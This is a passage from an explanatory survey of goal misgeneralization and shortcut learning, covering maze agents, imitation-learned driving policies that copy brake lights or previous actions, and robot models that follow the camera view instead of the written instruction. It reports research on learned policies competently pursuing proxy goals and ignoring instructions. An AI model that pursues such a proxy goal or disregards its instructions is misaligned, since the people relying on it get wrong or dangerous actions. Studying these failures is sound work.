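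Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the game with 5 by 5 mazes, pure colours and objects that were still recognisable after the reduction. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes. They measured an agent's preference by how often it reached one object before the other, and its competence by the number of steps it took. A trained agent needed 4 steps on average, and an agent moving at random needed 96. Competent agents accidentally stepped on an invisible object about 20 per cent of the time, so reaching an object first in 80 per cent of mazes counts as a full preference.

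They first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. When the line was green instead, many preferred the line, though others still preferred the gem. Changing the line's colour had apparently made shape more important than colour.

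### One colour channel at a time

The explanation that Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose depends on the red, green and blue values in an image, which the network receives as three separate grids called channels. Pure yellow is full red and full green with no blue, so an agent can find a yellow line using the red channel alone or the green channel alone. On a black background, the two choices have different consequences:

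| Objects in the test | Visible in the red channel | Visible in the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line and yellow gem | Both | Gem only |
| Green line and yellow gem | Gem only | Both |
| Red line and green line | Red line only | Green line only |

An agent that uses only the green channel goes to the gem in the first test because it cannot detect the red line. In the second test it detects both objects, so it can choose between them by shape. It would then seem to follow colour in one test and shape in the other.

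To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. The agents that favoured the green line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as the explanation predicts. This relationship accounted for 56 per cent of the variation between agents. The results for the red and green lines were also much more similar than on the original textured backgrounds, whose colours are unevenly spread across the channels.

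Colour channels explain only part of the behaviour. Another 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background, visible in only one colour channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected these agents to follow shape because they had no choice of channel. When given a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the gem, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain.

### Identical training with different seeds

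Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the differences between seeds to underspecification, in which several rules do equally well on held-out data and something as arbitrary as the seed can decide which one a network learns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) identifies underspecification as a key reason why models behave badly in real use.

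D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict, in which the highest training score requires a misleading cue. They mention a skin lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had made around suspicious lesions. Because the marks may reflect information that is not in the image, a model that ignored them would do worse in training. Retraining with another seed should then produce the same fault, whereas in an underspecified problem it may produce a different fault or none.

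To measure the effect, they trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9 per cent on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, and 19.7 per cent on heavily pixelated ones, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Most of the drop was common to all the networks, but the ordinary score was a poor guide to which would cope best with pixelation, so engineers could not have used it to choose a seed.

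In the mazes, the seed could determine which object an agent went to. Langosco and colleagues had found consistent behaviour across several seeds, but a single test can hide such differences. Most of the first 100 agents made the same choice when tested with the red line, then made different choices with the green one. Rarer differences appear only in large samples. Of 512 agents that learned to reach a white line, exactly one was highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If the strawberry engineers trained a second robot by the same procedure, the first robot's test results would be weak evidence about the second.

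### Wrong goal or wrong recognition?

The behaviour of Alexander's robot in the story fits two explanations. The robot might be trying to pick strawberries and have mistaken the nose for one, or it might be trying to pick anything red and round, in which case it recognised the nose correctly.

The usual definitions of goal misgeneralization concern behaviour. Langosco and colleagues apply the term when an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah, Varma and colleagues, describes a learned program that competently pursues an undesired goal that gives good results in training but bad results in new situations. Neither definition requires the inner search for plans that Hubinger and colleagues discuss, and Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments do not demonstrate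 such a search.

Langosco and colleagues also offer a formal test for whether a path through an environment looks goal-directed. It compares two explanations of the path τ:

1. Calculate the probability of the path if an agent were heading for some goal, averaged over all possible goals. This is p_agt(τ).
2. Calculate the probability of the path if a "device" with fixed reactions had produced it, averaged over all possible sets of reactions. This is p_dev(τ).
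3. If the reward is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average, classify the failure as goal misgeneralization.

They tried this on a 20-by-20 grid, with paths constructed to represent different failures. A path that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. A path that wandered randomly until it met a memorised route had a probability of 0.07. The test gave the right answers, but the calculation becomes impractical in a much larger environment.

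Some behaviour may not fit any simple goal. In the forum discussion *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*, one participant recalls that language models in odd circumstances stayed competent in some ways but behaved too strangely for the researchers to attribute a simple goal to them.

Engineers would need further evidence to distinguish a wrong goal from wrong recognition. If a sharper camera made the strawberry robot leave noses alone, poor recognition would be the better explanation. If the robot kept picking noses even with a perfect image, engineers could check whether some part of its network responded differently to noses and to strawberries. Such a difference would suggest a wrong goal, because the network would contain the information needed to avoid the mistake but the picking would not depend on it.

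The CoinRun results resemble the second case. The coin slightly affected the agents' behaviour, so the network must have detected it, but it made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates. The maze results are more ambiguous. A green-channel agent in a black maze goes to the yellow gem because it cannot detect the red line, so we can infer little about which object it would choose if it could detect both.

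One could object that "wrong recognition" and "wrong goal" are two names for the same mechanism. One robot could have a faulty strawberry detector that responds to everything red and round, while another has an accurate detector of red, round things. Both robots pick whatever their detector finds. The two detectors could contain identical numbers, in which case the robots would pick the same objects in every scene. Which name applied would then depend only on what the engineers had intended the detector to find.

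This objection is convincing for a simple policy that turns each image directly into a movement, but weaker for a machine with separate parts. In the harvester of Parsa and colleagues, an engineer could replace the detector's output with correct outlines of the strawberries. If the arm then left the nose alone, the fault must have been in the detector. The distinction also makes sense for a system that corrects itself. A colour-blind person who picks a green strawberry, tastes it and throws it away was evidently looking for a ripe one. There is no such evidence for Alexander's robot, because it leaves the nose in the bucket.

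Where the distinction does apply, it affects which repair will work. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers a policy that plans using a learned model of what its actions will do and a learned estimate of reward. Improving the model usually makes the policy more competent, but if the reward estimate is biased, the policy will then pursue the wrong goal more effectively. Better control of the arm, for example, would not stop the strawberry picker from reaching for the man's nose.

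### Predicting what an agent will pursue

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an agent's training history is enough to predict its choices. They trained 108 agents in mazes to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring. Twelve agents learned one goal, and the other 96 learned two in sequence. The tests covered all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some with colours and shapes that never appeared in training.

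They first checked whether each agent's choices were consistent. They gave every object a score, as chess ratings do for players, and assumed that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score A − score B)))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. The choices were therefore far from random, though training never required the agents to choose between these objects. This consistency makes it reasonable to say that an agent has preferences, but it does not explain how the network produces them.

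Shape generally mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem. Brown and Young link this to the tendencies of convolutional networks, but Langosco and colleagues used them too, so the result evidently also depends on the particular objects and images.

Preferences from the first stage of training also survived the second. Brown and Young model this by giving each colour and shape a value and adding the values to get an object's score. Training on an object raises its score to a fixed level, here called 1, and divides the increase between its features. Prominent features get more. Suppose that shape is twice as prominent as colour. As in the calculation with brightness and shape, the prominence counts twice, so shape receives four fifths of the increase and colour one fifth. An agent trained on a red cross and then on a red ring would develop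 as follows:

| Stage | Red | Cross | Ring | Score of red cross | Score of red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on a red cross | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| After training on a red ring | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.16 | 1.00 |

Red already has some value when the second stage begins, so the ring's shape gains 0.64 instead of the 0.80 it would have gained alone. Nothing in the second stage reduces the value of the cross. The agent in this simplified example would still prefer a red cross, even though its latest training rewarded only red rings.

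In the full model, training on one feature can also change the value of another. Brown and Young fitted it to an enlarged set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, the model predicted the preferences of agents with two stages well. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to matter less than which goals the agent has trained on. But Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that another seed could have given some of those agents different preferences, so the average patterns are more reliable than the results for any single agent.

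For the strawberry robot, this suggests that retraining in varied light might not remove an earlier preference for bright objects. Retraining would penalise that preference only if the new scenes included a bright object that competed with the bucket.

### Training on the worst cases

Brown and Young's method predicts preferences but does not correct them. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues try to prevent the failure by changing how a training program selects levels (*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, 2025). They start with a proxy goal, a wrong goal that earns nearly as much reward as the true one in training.

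Their method uses regret, the difference between the best reward possible in a level and the reward the agent actually earns. Suppose one in 1,000 of the strawberry robot's training scenes is an evening scene with a street lamp. A robot that always throws at the brightest thing earns 999 of 1,000 possible rewards, so ordinary training, which maximises average reward, might not correct the error. But its regret in the evening scene is 1, the highest possible. A program that selects scenes by regret would keep showing it that scene until it learned to throw at the bucket.

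Minimax regret training aims for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy comes within ε of this ideal, its average reward in any later mix of the same levels is within ε of the best possible. Ordinary training has no such guarantee, because a policy can come within ε of the best average reward in training and still pursue the proxy if the share of levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal is no larger than ε.

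They tested both approaches in three games, varying the share of training levels that separated the goals from zero to 10 per cent, with all-separating training as a further comparison. Ordinary training, which drew levels at random, needed a surprisingly large share:

| Game | True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed by ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
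| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

The 2 per cent that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method succeeded with 1 per cent. The most advanced method stores levels with high regret, makes edited copies of them and trains on both. When it was given the exact best possible reward for each level, it resisted goal misgeneralization in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

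Outside such simple games, a training program usually has to estimate the best possible reward from the agent's own attempts. In Keys and Chests, those estimates were so misleading that the advanced method did worse than ordinary training. Regret-based selection can't show the agent a situation that never arises in the available levels. The advanced method did succeed when it started with no levels that separated the goals but could create them through its edits. For the strawberry picker, someone would have to build a simulator that could produce street lamps and red noses, with correct rewards for both.

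### Reading the policy

Engineers might also find a bad rule by reading the policy before they know what to test. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents SYMPOL, a method that learns a policy as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions leading to an action. In one game, an agent had to avoid lava and reach a goal in the top right corner, and neither the lava nor the goal ever moved. The researchers could see from the tree that the agent had learned a solution for that layout only. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as they had expected.

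The work presents this as goal misgeneralization, but by Langosco and colleagues' definition it is closer to a failure of capability, because an agent that gets stuck is not competently pursuing another goal. The method still found a real fault. A strawberry picker's decision tree would be much harder to read if it tested the brightness of individual pixels, because a rule for finding gleam could be spread over thousands of them.

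## Driving by imitation: learning from the brake light

The maze agents learned from rewards for their own moves, but many driving systems learn by imitation. Engineers record a skilled driver and train a policy to reproduce the driver's actions. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, labels each camera frame with the driver's steering, throttle or braking at that moment, so the policy trains much like an image classifier. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces the approach back to ALVINN, a neural network that turned road images into steering commands. PilotNet, a later network trained on human demonstrations, steered a car on real roads.

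Once a policy is driving, its mistakes affect the images it receives next, unlike those of a classifier that calls a husky a wolf. If the policy steers slightly too far left, the next image shows the road from further left, a view that good drivers rarely recorded. The policy is more likely to make a mistake there, and each mistake can take the car further from anything in the recordings.

Suppose a policy chooses wrongly in one frame out of a hundred and the camera takes ten frames a second. The policy will make a mistake every ten seconds on average. These mistakes can take the car off the driver's path and into unfamiliar views, where the policy does worse. Its own actions therefore cause a distribution shift, even if the town, weather and light stay the same. It would still score 99 per cent on held-out recordings, because every frame in them comes from the driver's own path.

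### The brake light

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine describe a cue that is harmless in the training recordings but dangerous once the policy drives. Two policies learn from the same recordings with the same kind of network. Policy A receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Policy B receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only B drives well. Policy A has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking, not a reason for it.

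The car is an illustration, and de Haan and colleagues did not build it. A made-up recording of 100 frames shows how the two results fit together. Each frame shows the brake light just before the driver chose an action, so the light lags one frame behind the brake.

| Frames | Road | Driver | Light in recording | "Brake if the light is on", tested on the recording | The same rule at the wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
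| 1–40 | Clear | Does not brake | Off | Right | Does not brake |
| 41 | Pedestrian steps out | Brakes | Off | Wrong | Does not brake |
| 42–70 | Pedestrian ahead | Brakes | On | Right | Does not brake, because the light is still off |
| 71 | Clear | Releases brake | On | Wrong | (After the collision) |
| 72–100 | Clear | Does not brake | Off | Right | (After the collision) |

On the recording, the rule is right in 98 frames out of 100. It is wrong only when the driver's action changes, and it is right again in the next frame because the driver has pressed the brake. When the rule drives the car, nobody presses the brake, so the light never comes on and the mistake in frame 41 continues until the collision. If something turned the light on, the rule would keep braking and the car would never move again.

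The recording also suggests why extra information can do harm. A network will sometimes fail to find the pedestrian in the image, particularly early in training. If it misses the pedestrian in 5 of the 30 frames, the rule "brake for a pedestrian" gets 95 frames right, fewer than the rule based on the light. A small lamp that is always in the same place is far easier to detect than a person, which makes it the more available cue in Hermann and colleagues' sense. Masking the dashboard leaves only the harder cue, the pedestrian.

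### More information, worse driving

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They trained some policies with the demonstrator's previous action and others without it. In the games, this action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the policies predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly, but those that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never matched them. In Pong, they predicted the demonstrator's moves better than the other policies but scored lower.

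De Haan and colleagues cite driving results that Dequan Wang and colleagues published in 2019, from a realistic simulation based on the game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's recent path had a lower prediction error than one that did not (0.834 against 0.989). But it drove about half as far (144.92 against 268.95) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38).

Statistics from the recordings cannot reliably separate causes from effects. In MountainCar, a task in which a car has to rock its way up a hill, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input carried about the demonstrator's next action. The previous action carried 0.654 bits, more than the 0.377 bits carried by one of the two real causes. A standard test for causes measures what each input adds once the previous state and action are known. All three inputs added almost nothing, so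 by this test, none of them would have counted as a cause.

An experimenter could test whether the brake light makes the driver brake by switching the light on and off by hand. The driver's braking would not change. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes how a hazard on the road makes the driver brake, which turns on the light. The light and the braking are correlated only while someone who responds to hazards is driving.

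### Choosing what the policy may use

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose is to train policies on many different subsets of the available information and then find out which subset works:

1. Turn each image into a short list of numbers that describe separate factors, such as the position of the ball. For Pong the list had 30 numbers.
2. Train one network to imitate the demonstrator with a random subset of the factors switched off in each example. The network also receives a list of which factors are on, so it learns a policy for every subset.
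3. Try out subsets. In one version, the policy for a subset plays a whole game and the program records the total reward. In the other, an expert says what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most, and the program compares their choices with the expert's.
4. Fit a weight to each factor from these results, and try subsets with high total weights more often.
5. Keep the subset with the highest total weight.

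Thirty factors form more than a billion subsets, so the program scores individual factors instead of whole subsets. Suppose a car has only two factors, the brake light and the pedestrian, and trial drives earn a reward of 0 with neither, 0 with the light alone, 10 with the pedestrian alone and 2 with both. Switching on the pedestrian factor raises the reward by 6 on average, and switching on the light factor lowers it by 4, so the program keeps the pedestrian and drops the light.

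On the two control tasks, tens of trial runs were enough to bring the policies close to the performance of policies that had never received the previous action. In two of the three games, including Pong, trial runs removed the whole gap that the extra information had caused, and in the third they removed part of it. Expert queries worked on the control tasks but not in the games. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with an expert is an imperfect substitute for the real reward.

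The method depends on its first step, separating the input into factors. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the three inputs of MountainCar together, so that no single number represented the previous action, results became worse with both kinds of trial. A street scene is much harder to separate than a game of Pong, and they acknowledge that they tested the method only in simplified settings. Trial runs also involve letting bad policies drive, so for a car they require a simulator. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) avoids both rewards and expert queries by varying the situation in which a demonstration starts, but it tests this only on two small control tasks.

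### Cars that stop and do not restart

Removing the misleading input is harder when the policy needs it. A single camera image does not show how fast the car is moving, so in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) gave their policy the car's speed along with the image and a command such as "turn left". In the recordings, a car standing still in one frame, for instance at a red light, was nearly always still in the next, so the policy learned to link low speed with not accelerating. It stopped too often and then had trouble starting again, which the researchers call the inertia problem.

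Codevilla and colleagues worked in CARLA, a driving simulator, where an expert program with exact knowledge of its surroundings supplied the demonstrations. Their NoCrash test has three levels of traffic. A drive succeeds if the car reaches its goal in time without a significant collision. They attributed a failure to inertia when the car ran out of time after at least eight seconds without moving or using the throttle.

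The share of drives that failed through inertia rose with the amount of training data, and in most conditions a policy trained on 10 hours of driving did better than one trained on 100. Most of the extra hours showed the same common situations, which strengthened the misleading correlation.

To reduce the problem, Codevilla and colleagues also trained the image network to predict the car's speed. This encouraged it to pick up visible signs of how fast the car should go, such as free space ahead or the state of a traffic light, so that the policy depended less on the speed reading. The table gives the percentage of successful drives.

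| Traffic | Familiar town and weather: without / with speed prediction | New town and weather: without / with speed prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92 / 97 | 66 / 90 |
| Regular | 72 / 83 | 54 / 56 |
| Dense | 28 / 42 | 13 / 24 |

The remedy helped most on empty roads in a new town but made little difference in regular traffic there. Some cars still failed to restart. The random seed also mattered, as it did with the maze agents. Of two policies trained identically except for the seed, one often drove into other vehicles and the other tended to stop for no reason.

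### Copying the previous action

A policy may be able to infer the driver's last action from two successive frames, even without a speed reading or a brake light. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car waiting at a red light. A policy that repeats the driver's last action is right in every frame except the one in which the driver pulls away, but if it were driving, it would stay stopped at the light indefinitely.

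Wen and colleagues experimented with six simulated bodies, such as a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker, rather than cars. Each policy received the joint positions at two successive moments. To detect copying, they trained a separate network to predict a body's next action from its previous nine. The imitators' actions were easier to predict than the expert's in all six cases, and for the hopper the prediction error was about eight times smaller. Some policies trained to imitate a running body never started to move.

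Deleting everything about the previous action would also delete useful information, since the right action is often the same as the last one. Wen and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features and the correct next action, and trained the policy to make that prediction fail. This removes only the information about the previous action that the next action doesn't already provide. They also limited the total information that the policy could pass from its inputs to its decision. The table gives average rewards for three of the bodies. In DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an older method, an expert gives the correct actions for situations the policy has reached, and the policy is retrained with those answers added to its training data.

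| Method | Hopper | Walker | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation, two moments | 293 | 592 | 820 |
| Wen and colleagues' method | 1,086 | 1,296 | 1,250 |
| DAgger, 100 expert answers | 978 | 701 | 1,080 |
| DAgger, 1,000 expert answers | 1,120 | 2,170 | 1,270 |
| Expert | 1,780 | 2,428 | 1,336 |

For the hopper, a version of the method without the general limit on information predicted the expert's actions with ten times the error of ordinary imitation, yet it earned more than twice the reward. An engineer choosing by prediction error would have picked the worse one. The method did not yet significantly improve policies that worked from images, which a camera-based car would need.

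### Large driving models in 2025 and 2026

Current end-to-end driving models, which go from sensor data to a planned path in one trained system, are much larger, and some are built on models pretrained on images and text, but researchers still report the old problem. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) blames causal confusion for the drop in performance when such models' actions affect the situations they face next. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) calls shortcut learning an open challenge in end-to-end driving. It adds that the gains from language models could also come from shortcuts, because standard driving scores can't be used to distinguish such gains from real ones.

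Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, show how little a driving score can reveal. They removed the current camera images from the inputs of a planner called DrivoR and retrained it to use stored features from earlier drives past the same spot. Those features can contain the road layout but not the cars, pedestrians or signals of the current drive. The planner still received the car's own motion and a navigation command.

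One of the two main tests, NAVSIM, shows the planner one moment from a real recorded drive and scores its plan for the next four seconds. The other, Bench2Drive, has the planner drive whole routes in the CARLA simulator, where its actions determine what comes next.

| Planner's input | NAVSIM score (version 1) | Bench2Drive routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Motion, command and current images | 93.7 | 30.5% |
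| Motion, command and memories of the place | 91.1 | 9.5% |
| Motion and command only | 72.9 | 2.4% |

On NAVSIM, the planner without current images scored within three points of the one with them. In most of the examined scenes where it stopped correctly at a crosswalk or a red light, the car's starting motion already showed that the human driver had begun to brake. That motion is a cue to brake, like the light on the dashboard. On Bench2Drive, every drive starts from a standstill, so the starting motion doesn't provide this cue, and the planner's decisions affect the rest of the drive for much longer than the four seconds used in NAVSIM.

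The result shows a weakness in the test more than in the planner. Löwens and colleagues retrained the planner to work without current images, so its score shows that a shortcut was enough for NAVSIM, but not whether the ordinary DrivoR uses it. A longer drive does not necessarily make a better test. On a set of mostly straight routes lasting up to 56 seconds, the planner with memories scored 32.2 and the one with cameras scored 36.4.

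*Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) gives direct evidence of copying in a recent model. Lee trained a simulated drone's policy on about 5.5 million frames of expert flight through forests. Its typical error on held-out frames was 0.02 metres per second, but it failed all 60 test missions. Lee then replaced one input at a time with the same input from another frame. Changing the camera image or goal changed the policy's command by 0.01 metres per second, while changing the previous command changed it by 0.85. When Lee withheld the previous command, the policy relied on the measured velocity instead, much as some classifiers replace one shortcut with another. The study is a preprint by a single author at a drone company, with one training run per method, but the swaps leave little doubt about which input the policy used.

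### Do corrections solve the problem?

Arguably, these failures come from training on recordings alone, and DAgger has offered a remedy since 2011. In the invented example, the policy that relies on the light drives past the pedestrian in a simulator, and an expert labels those 30 frames "brake", although the light is off in all of them. With these frames added to the recording, the light rule is right in only 98 of 130 frames, or 75 per cent. The imperfect pedestrian rule is right in 120, or 92 per cent, if it misses the pedestrian as often as before. Training now favours the pedestrian rule, without anyone having to guess that the light was the problem.

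Wen and colleagues' results support the reply for simple bodies, since 1,000 expert answers brought the walker and the half-cheetah close to the expert. De Haan and colleagues found that the number of answers DAgger needed to overcome the misleading input varied from hundreds in MountainCar to tens of thousands for a hopper. For large driving models, the expert is usually a program inside a simulator. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes DAgger as the more efficient choice where such an expert exists, because trial-and-error training of a large model takes a great deal of computation.

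*RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026), the best recent test on a large driving model, only partly supports the reply. It started from SimLingo, a camera-based model built on a vision-language model, which completed 67.27 per cent of Bench2Drive routes successfully. About 80 per cent of SimLingo's failures involved collisions. After conventional DAgger, the success rate was 66.66 per cent, so the corrections made no measurable improvement.

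Zhong and colleagues found several faults in the corrections. When they checked the expert's plans for the moments before a collision, roughly 30 per cent would still have led to a crash. The expert also reacted to vehicles outside the model's field of view. A policy cannot learn to brake for a car that is not in its image, and training it to do so may teach it to brake in response to something else in the image. The improved method considers swerving as well as braking, takes over close to the last moment when a crash can be avoided, and hides from the expert what the model cannot see. This raised the success rate to 73.51 per cent. On a test with unfamiliar objects and situations, the success rate rose from 55 to 66 per cent, and on long routes the driving score rose from 22 to 44.

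The gains are substantial, but the improved model still fails on more than a quarter of the Bench2Drive routes. Zhong and colleagues did not test which cues it uses, so it is unclear how many of the remaining failures come from copying or from a misread cue. Lee did test this on the drone. One round of DAgger raised its success rate from zero to 21.1 per cent, but after a second round the rate was only 12.8 per cent, and the policies still copied the previous command on expert frames. A separate safety program that remembered nearby obstacles and overrode dangerous commands raised success to 52.2 per cent without changing the policy.

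Corrections therefore look necessary for learned driving, but the evidence from 2026 does not show that they solve most of the problem when a policy works from camera images. They also suit some cues better than others. A brake light, a speed reading or a previous command stops matching the right action as soon as the policy makes a mistake, so the policy's own drives produce the examples it needs. The gleam of the strawberry robot's bucket does not depend on what the robot does, so corrections collected only in the sun would not reveal that the cue is misleading.

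## Robots that ignore the instruction and follow the camera view

A driving policy can use a brake light to decide when to brake. A robot that takes written instructions also has to work out which task to do, and it can use a visual cue for that too. If every demonstration of a task was recorded from the same camera position, the policy can choose the task from the camera view and ignore the instruction.

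### From an instruction to a movement

A vision-language-action (VLA) model, the kind of policy that Yang tried on strawberries, builds on what a pretrained vision-language model has learned about how words relate to images. It turns an instruction into movements as follows:

1. An image network turns each camera image into tokens, lists of numbers that each represent a patch of the image. The words of the instruction become tokens too.
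2. The layers of the vision-language model combine the tokens by attention, a calculation that sets how much each token draws on the others.
3. An action component turns the result into movements. In some models, the language network outputs actions in the same way as it outputs words. In others, such as π0 from the company Physical Intelligence, a separate network called the action expert produces a run of movements.
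4. The robot carries out the movements, and the model receives new images.

VLA models are trained to imitate recordings of robots performing tasks. Most then need fine-tuning, which is further training on demonstrations of the particular task and robot. Gerigk and colleagues point out that the design assumes that what the model has learned about language will carry over to its choice of action.

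Robot builders often pool recordings from many laboratories. The largest open collection, Open X-Embodiment (OXE), holds over a million episodes, but each laboratory recorded its part with its own robots, furniture and cameras. Xing and colleagues counted 182,158 tasks in OXE and found only 165 that occur in more than one sub-dataset. Most sub-datasets contain fewer than ten tasks. The opening images within a sub-dataset were also far more alike than the images in ordinary photo collections, and different sub-datasets hardly overlapped.

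Some links between scene and task arise by accident. In a sub-dataset from Berkeley, human activity changed the background over time while the recorded task also changed, so the background became a clue to the task.

### The spoon and the coke can

Xing and colleagues tested whether policies use such clues by running three OXE-trained policies in SIMPLER, a simulator that reproduces scenes from two OXE sub-datasets, Bridge and RT-1. The policies were told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from Bridge, but all three consistently picked up a coke can, a task found only in RT-1. Xing and colleagues attribute this to the link between each laboratory's scenes and its tasks, but they do not identify which property of the scene served as the cue.

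Ordinary training does little to prevent this, for a reason that *APT* (2026) sets out formally. Suppose that the image leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty, on average, about the instruction. The lowest training loss for a policy that receives only images (L_VA) is then at most ε above the lowest loss for one that also receives instructions (L_VLA):

L_VLA ≤ L_VA ≤ L_VLA + ε

If every scene came with a single task, ε would be zero and the instruction could not reduce the loss. If one scene in ten came with two equally likely tasks and the rest with one, ε would be 0.1 bits. The inequality shows that ignoring the instruction raises the loss only slightly, but it does not show that training will produce a policy that ignores it. To support that further claim, *APT* relies on the tendency of training to favour simpler rules.

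Leaving out the instructions can also make little difference in practice. In *LangForce* (2026), a VLA model trained without any instructions succeeded in 44.6 per cent of trials across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8 per cent for the same kind of model trained with them. This result shows that the test is weak, as did the driving planner that scored well without current camera images, but it doesn't show that the normally trained model ignored its instructions.

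### Measuring the link between view and task

The formal condition for a shortcut says only whether the relevant factor *u*, here the task, and the irrelevant factor *v*, here the camera view, are dependent. Xing and colleagues also measure how strongly. They use mutual information, I(u, v), the number of bits that knowing one factor reveals about the other. Dividing it by the average entropy of the two factors gives a number between 0 (unrelated) and 1 (each determines the other):

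normalised mutual information = 2 × I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

Entropy, H, measures variety in bits. A factor with *k* equally likely values has an entropy of log₂ *k*, so four equally common tasks give 2 bits.

Consider a collection made of two sub-datasets of equal size that share no tasks and no views. Within each sub-dataset, every task occurs with every view in the same proportions. The view then reveals which sub-dataset an episode came from, which is worth 1 bit, and nothing else about the task. The entropy of the task across the whole collection is the average of its entropies within the two sub-datasets, plus 1 bit for the choice of sub-dataset. The same is true of the view. If C is the sum of all four entropies within the sub-datasets, then H(u) + H(v) = C/2 + 2, and the formula becomes:

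normalised mutual information = 2 / (C/2 + 2) = 4 / (C + 4)

| Contents of each sub-dataset | C in bits | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 task, 1 view | 0 | 1 |
| 2 tasks, 2 views | 4 | 1/2 |
| 4 tasks, 4 views | 8 | 1/3 |

Variety within the sub-datasets weakens the link between view and task without removing it, because the view still gives 1 bit of information about the task in every row. With four tasks in each sub-dataset, a policy that recognises the view can rule out half of the eight tasks, but it needs the instruction to choose among the other four.

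Breaking the link requires the sub-datasets to share tasks or views. Xing and colleagues derive an upper limit on the normalised mutual information that falls to zero when the sub-datasets overlap completely, but their proof holds only if the shared tasks and views are equally common in both. For example, two sub-datasets might both contain tasks A and B and views A and B, with task A and view A each appearing in 90 per cent of episodes in the first, and task B and view B each appearing in 90 per cent of episodes in the second. The overlap is complete, so the limit is zero, but the actual value is 0.32. Sharing a few episodes therefore does not guarantee that the shortcut is gone.

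### A third object on a real arm

Xing and colleagues also tested π0 on a real robot arm with a camera on each side. They filmed 20 demonstrations of the arm putting a tissue bag on a plate, all from the left, and 20 of it putting a snack bag on the plate, all from the right. Both bags were always on the table. The researchers fine-tuned π0 on these demonstrations, then gave it each instruction with the view from the other camera.

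People scored each trial from video. A trial got 1 if the robot clearly did the task associated with the camera view, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, even if it failed. The average score is the shortcut degree, a version of the shortcut rate that allows half points.

| Training data | Shortcut degree | OOD success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, each with its own view | 0.6 | 0.2 |
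| The same, plus a third object filmed from both sides | 0 | 0.75 |
| The same two tasks, plus synthetic images from the other side | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The third object linked the sub-datasets. Each view now occurred with two different tasks, so a policy could no longer choose the correct task from the view alone. If the third object made up half of the episodes, the normalised mutual information would fall from 1 to 0.4. The robot still never saw a demonstration of the tissue bag task from the right, but it usually completed the task from that view. The percentages are rough because each condition had ten trials, but the change is large.

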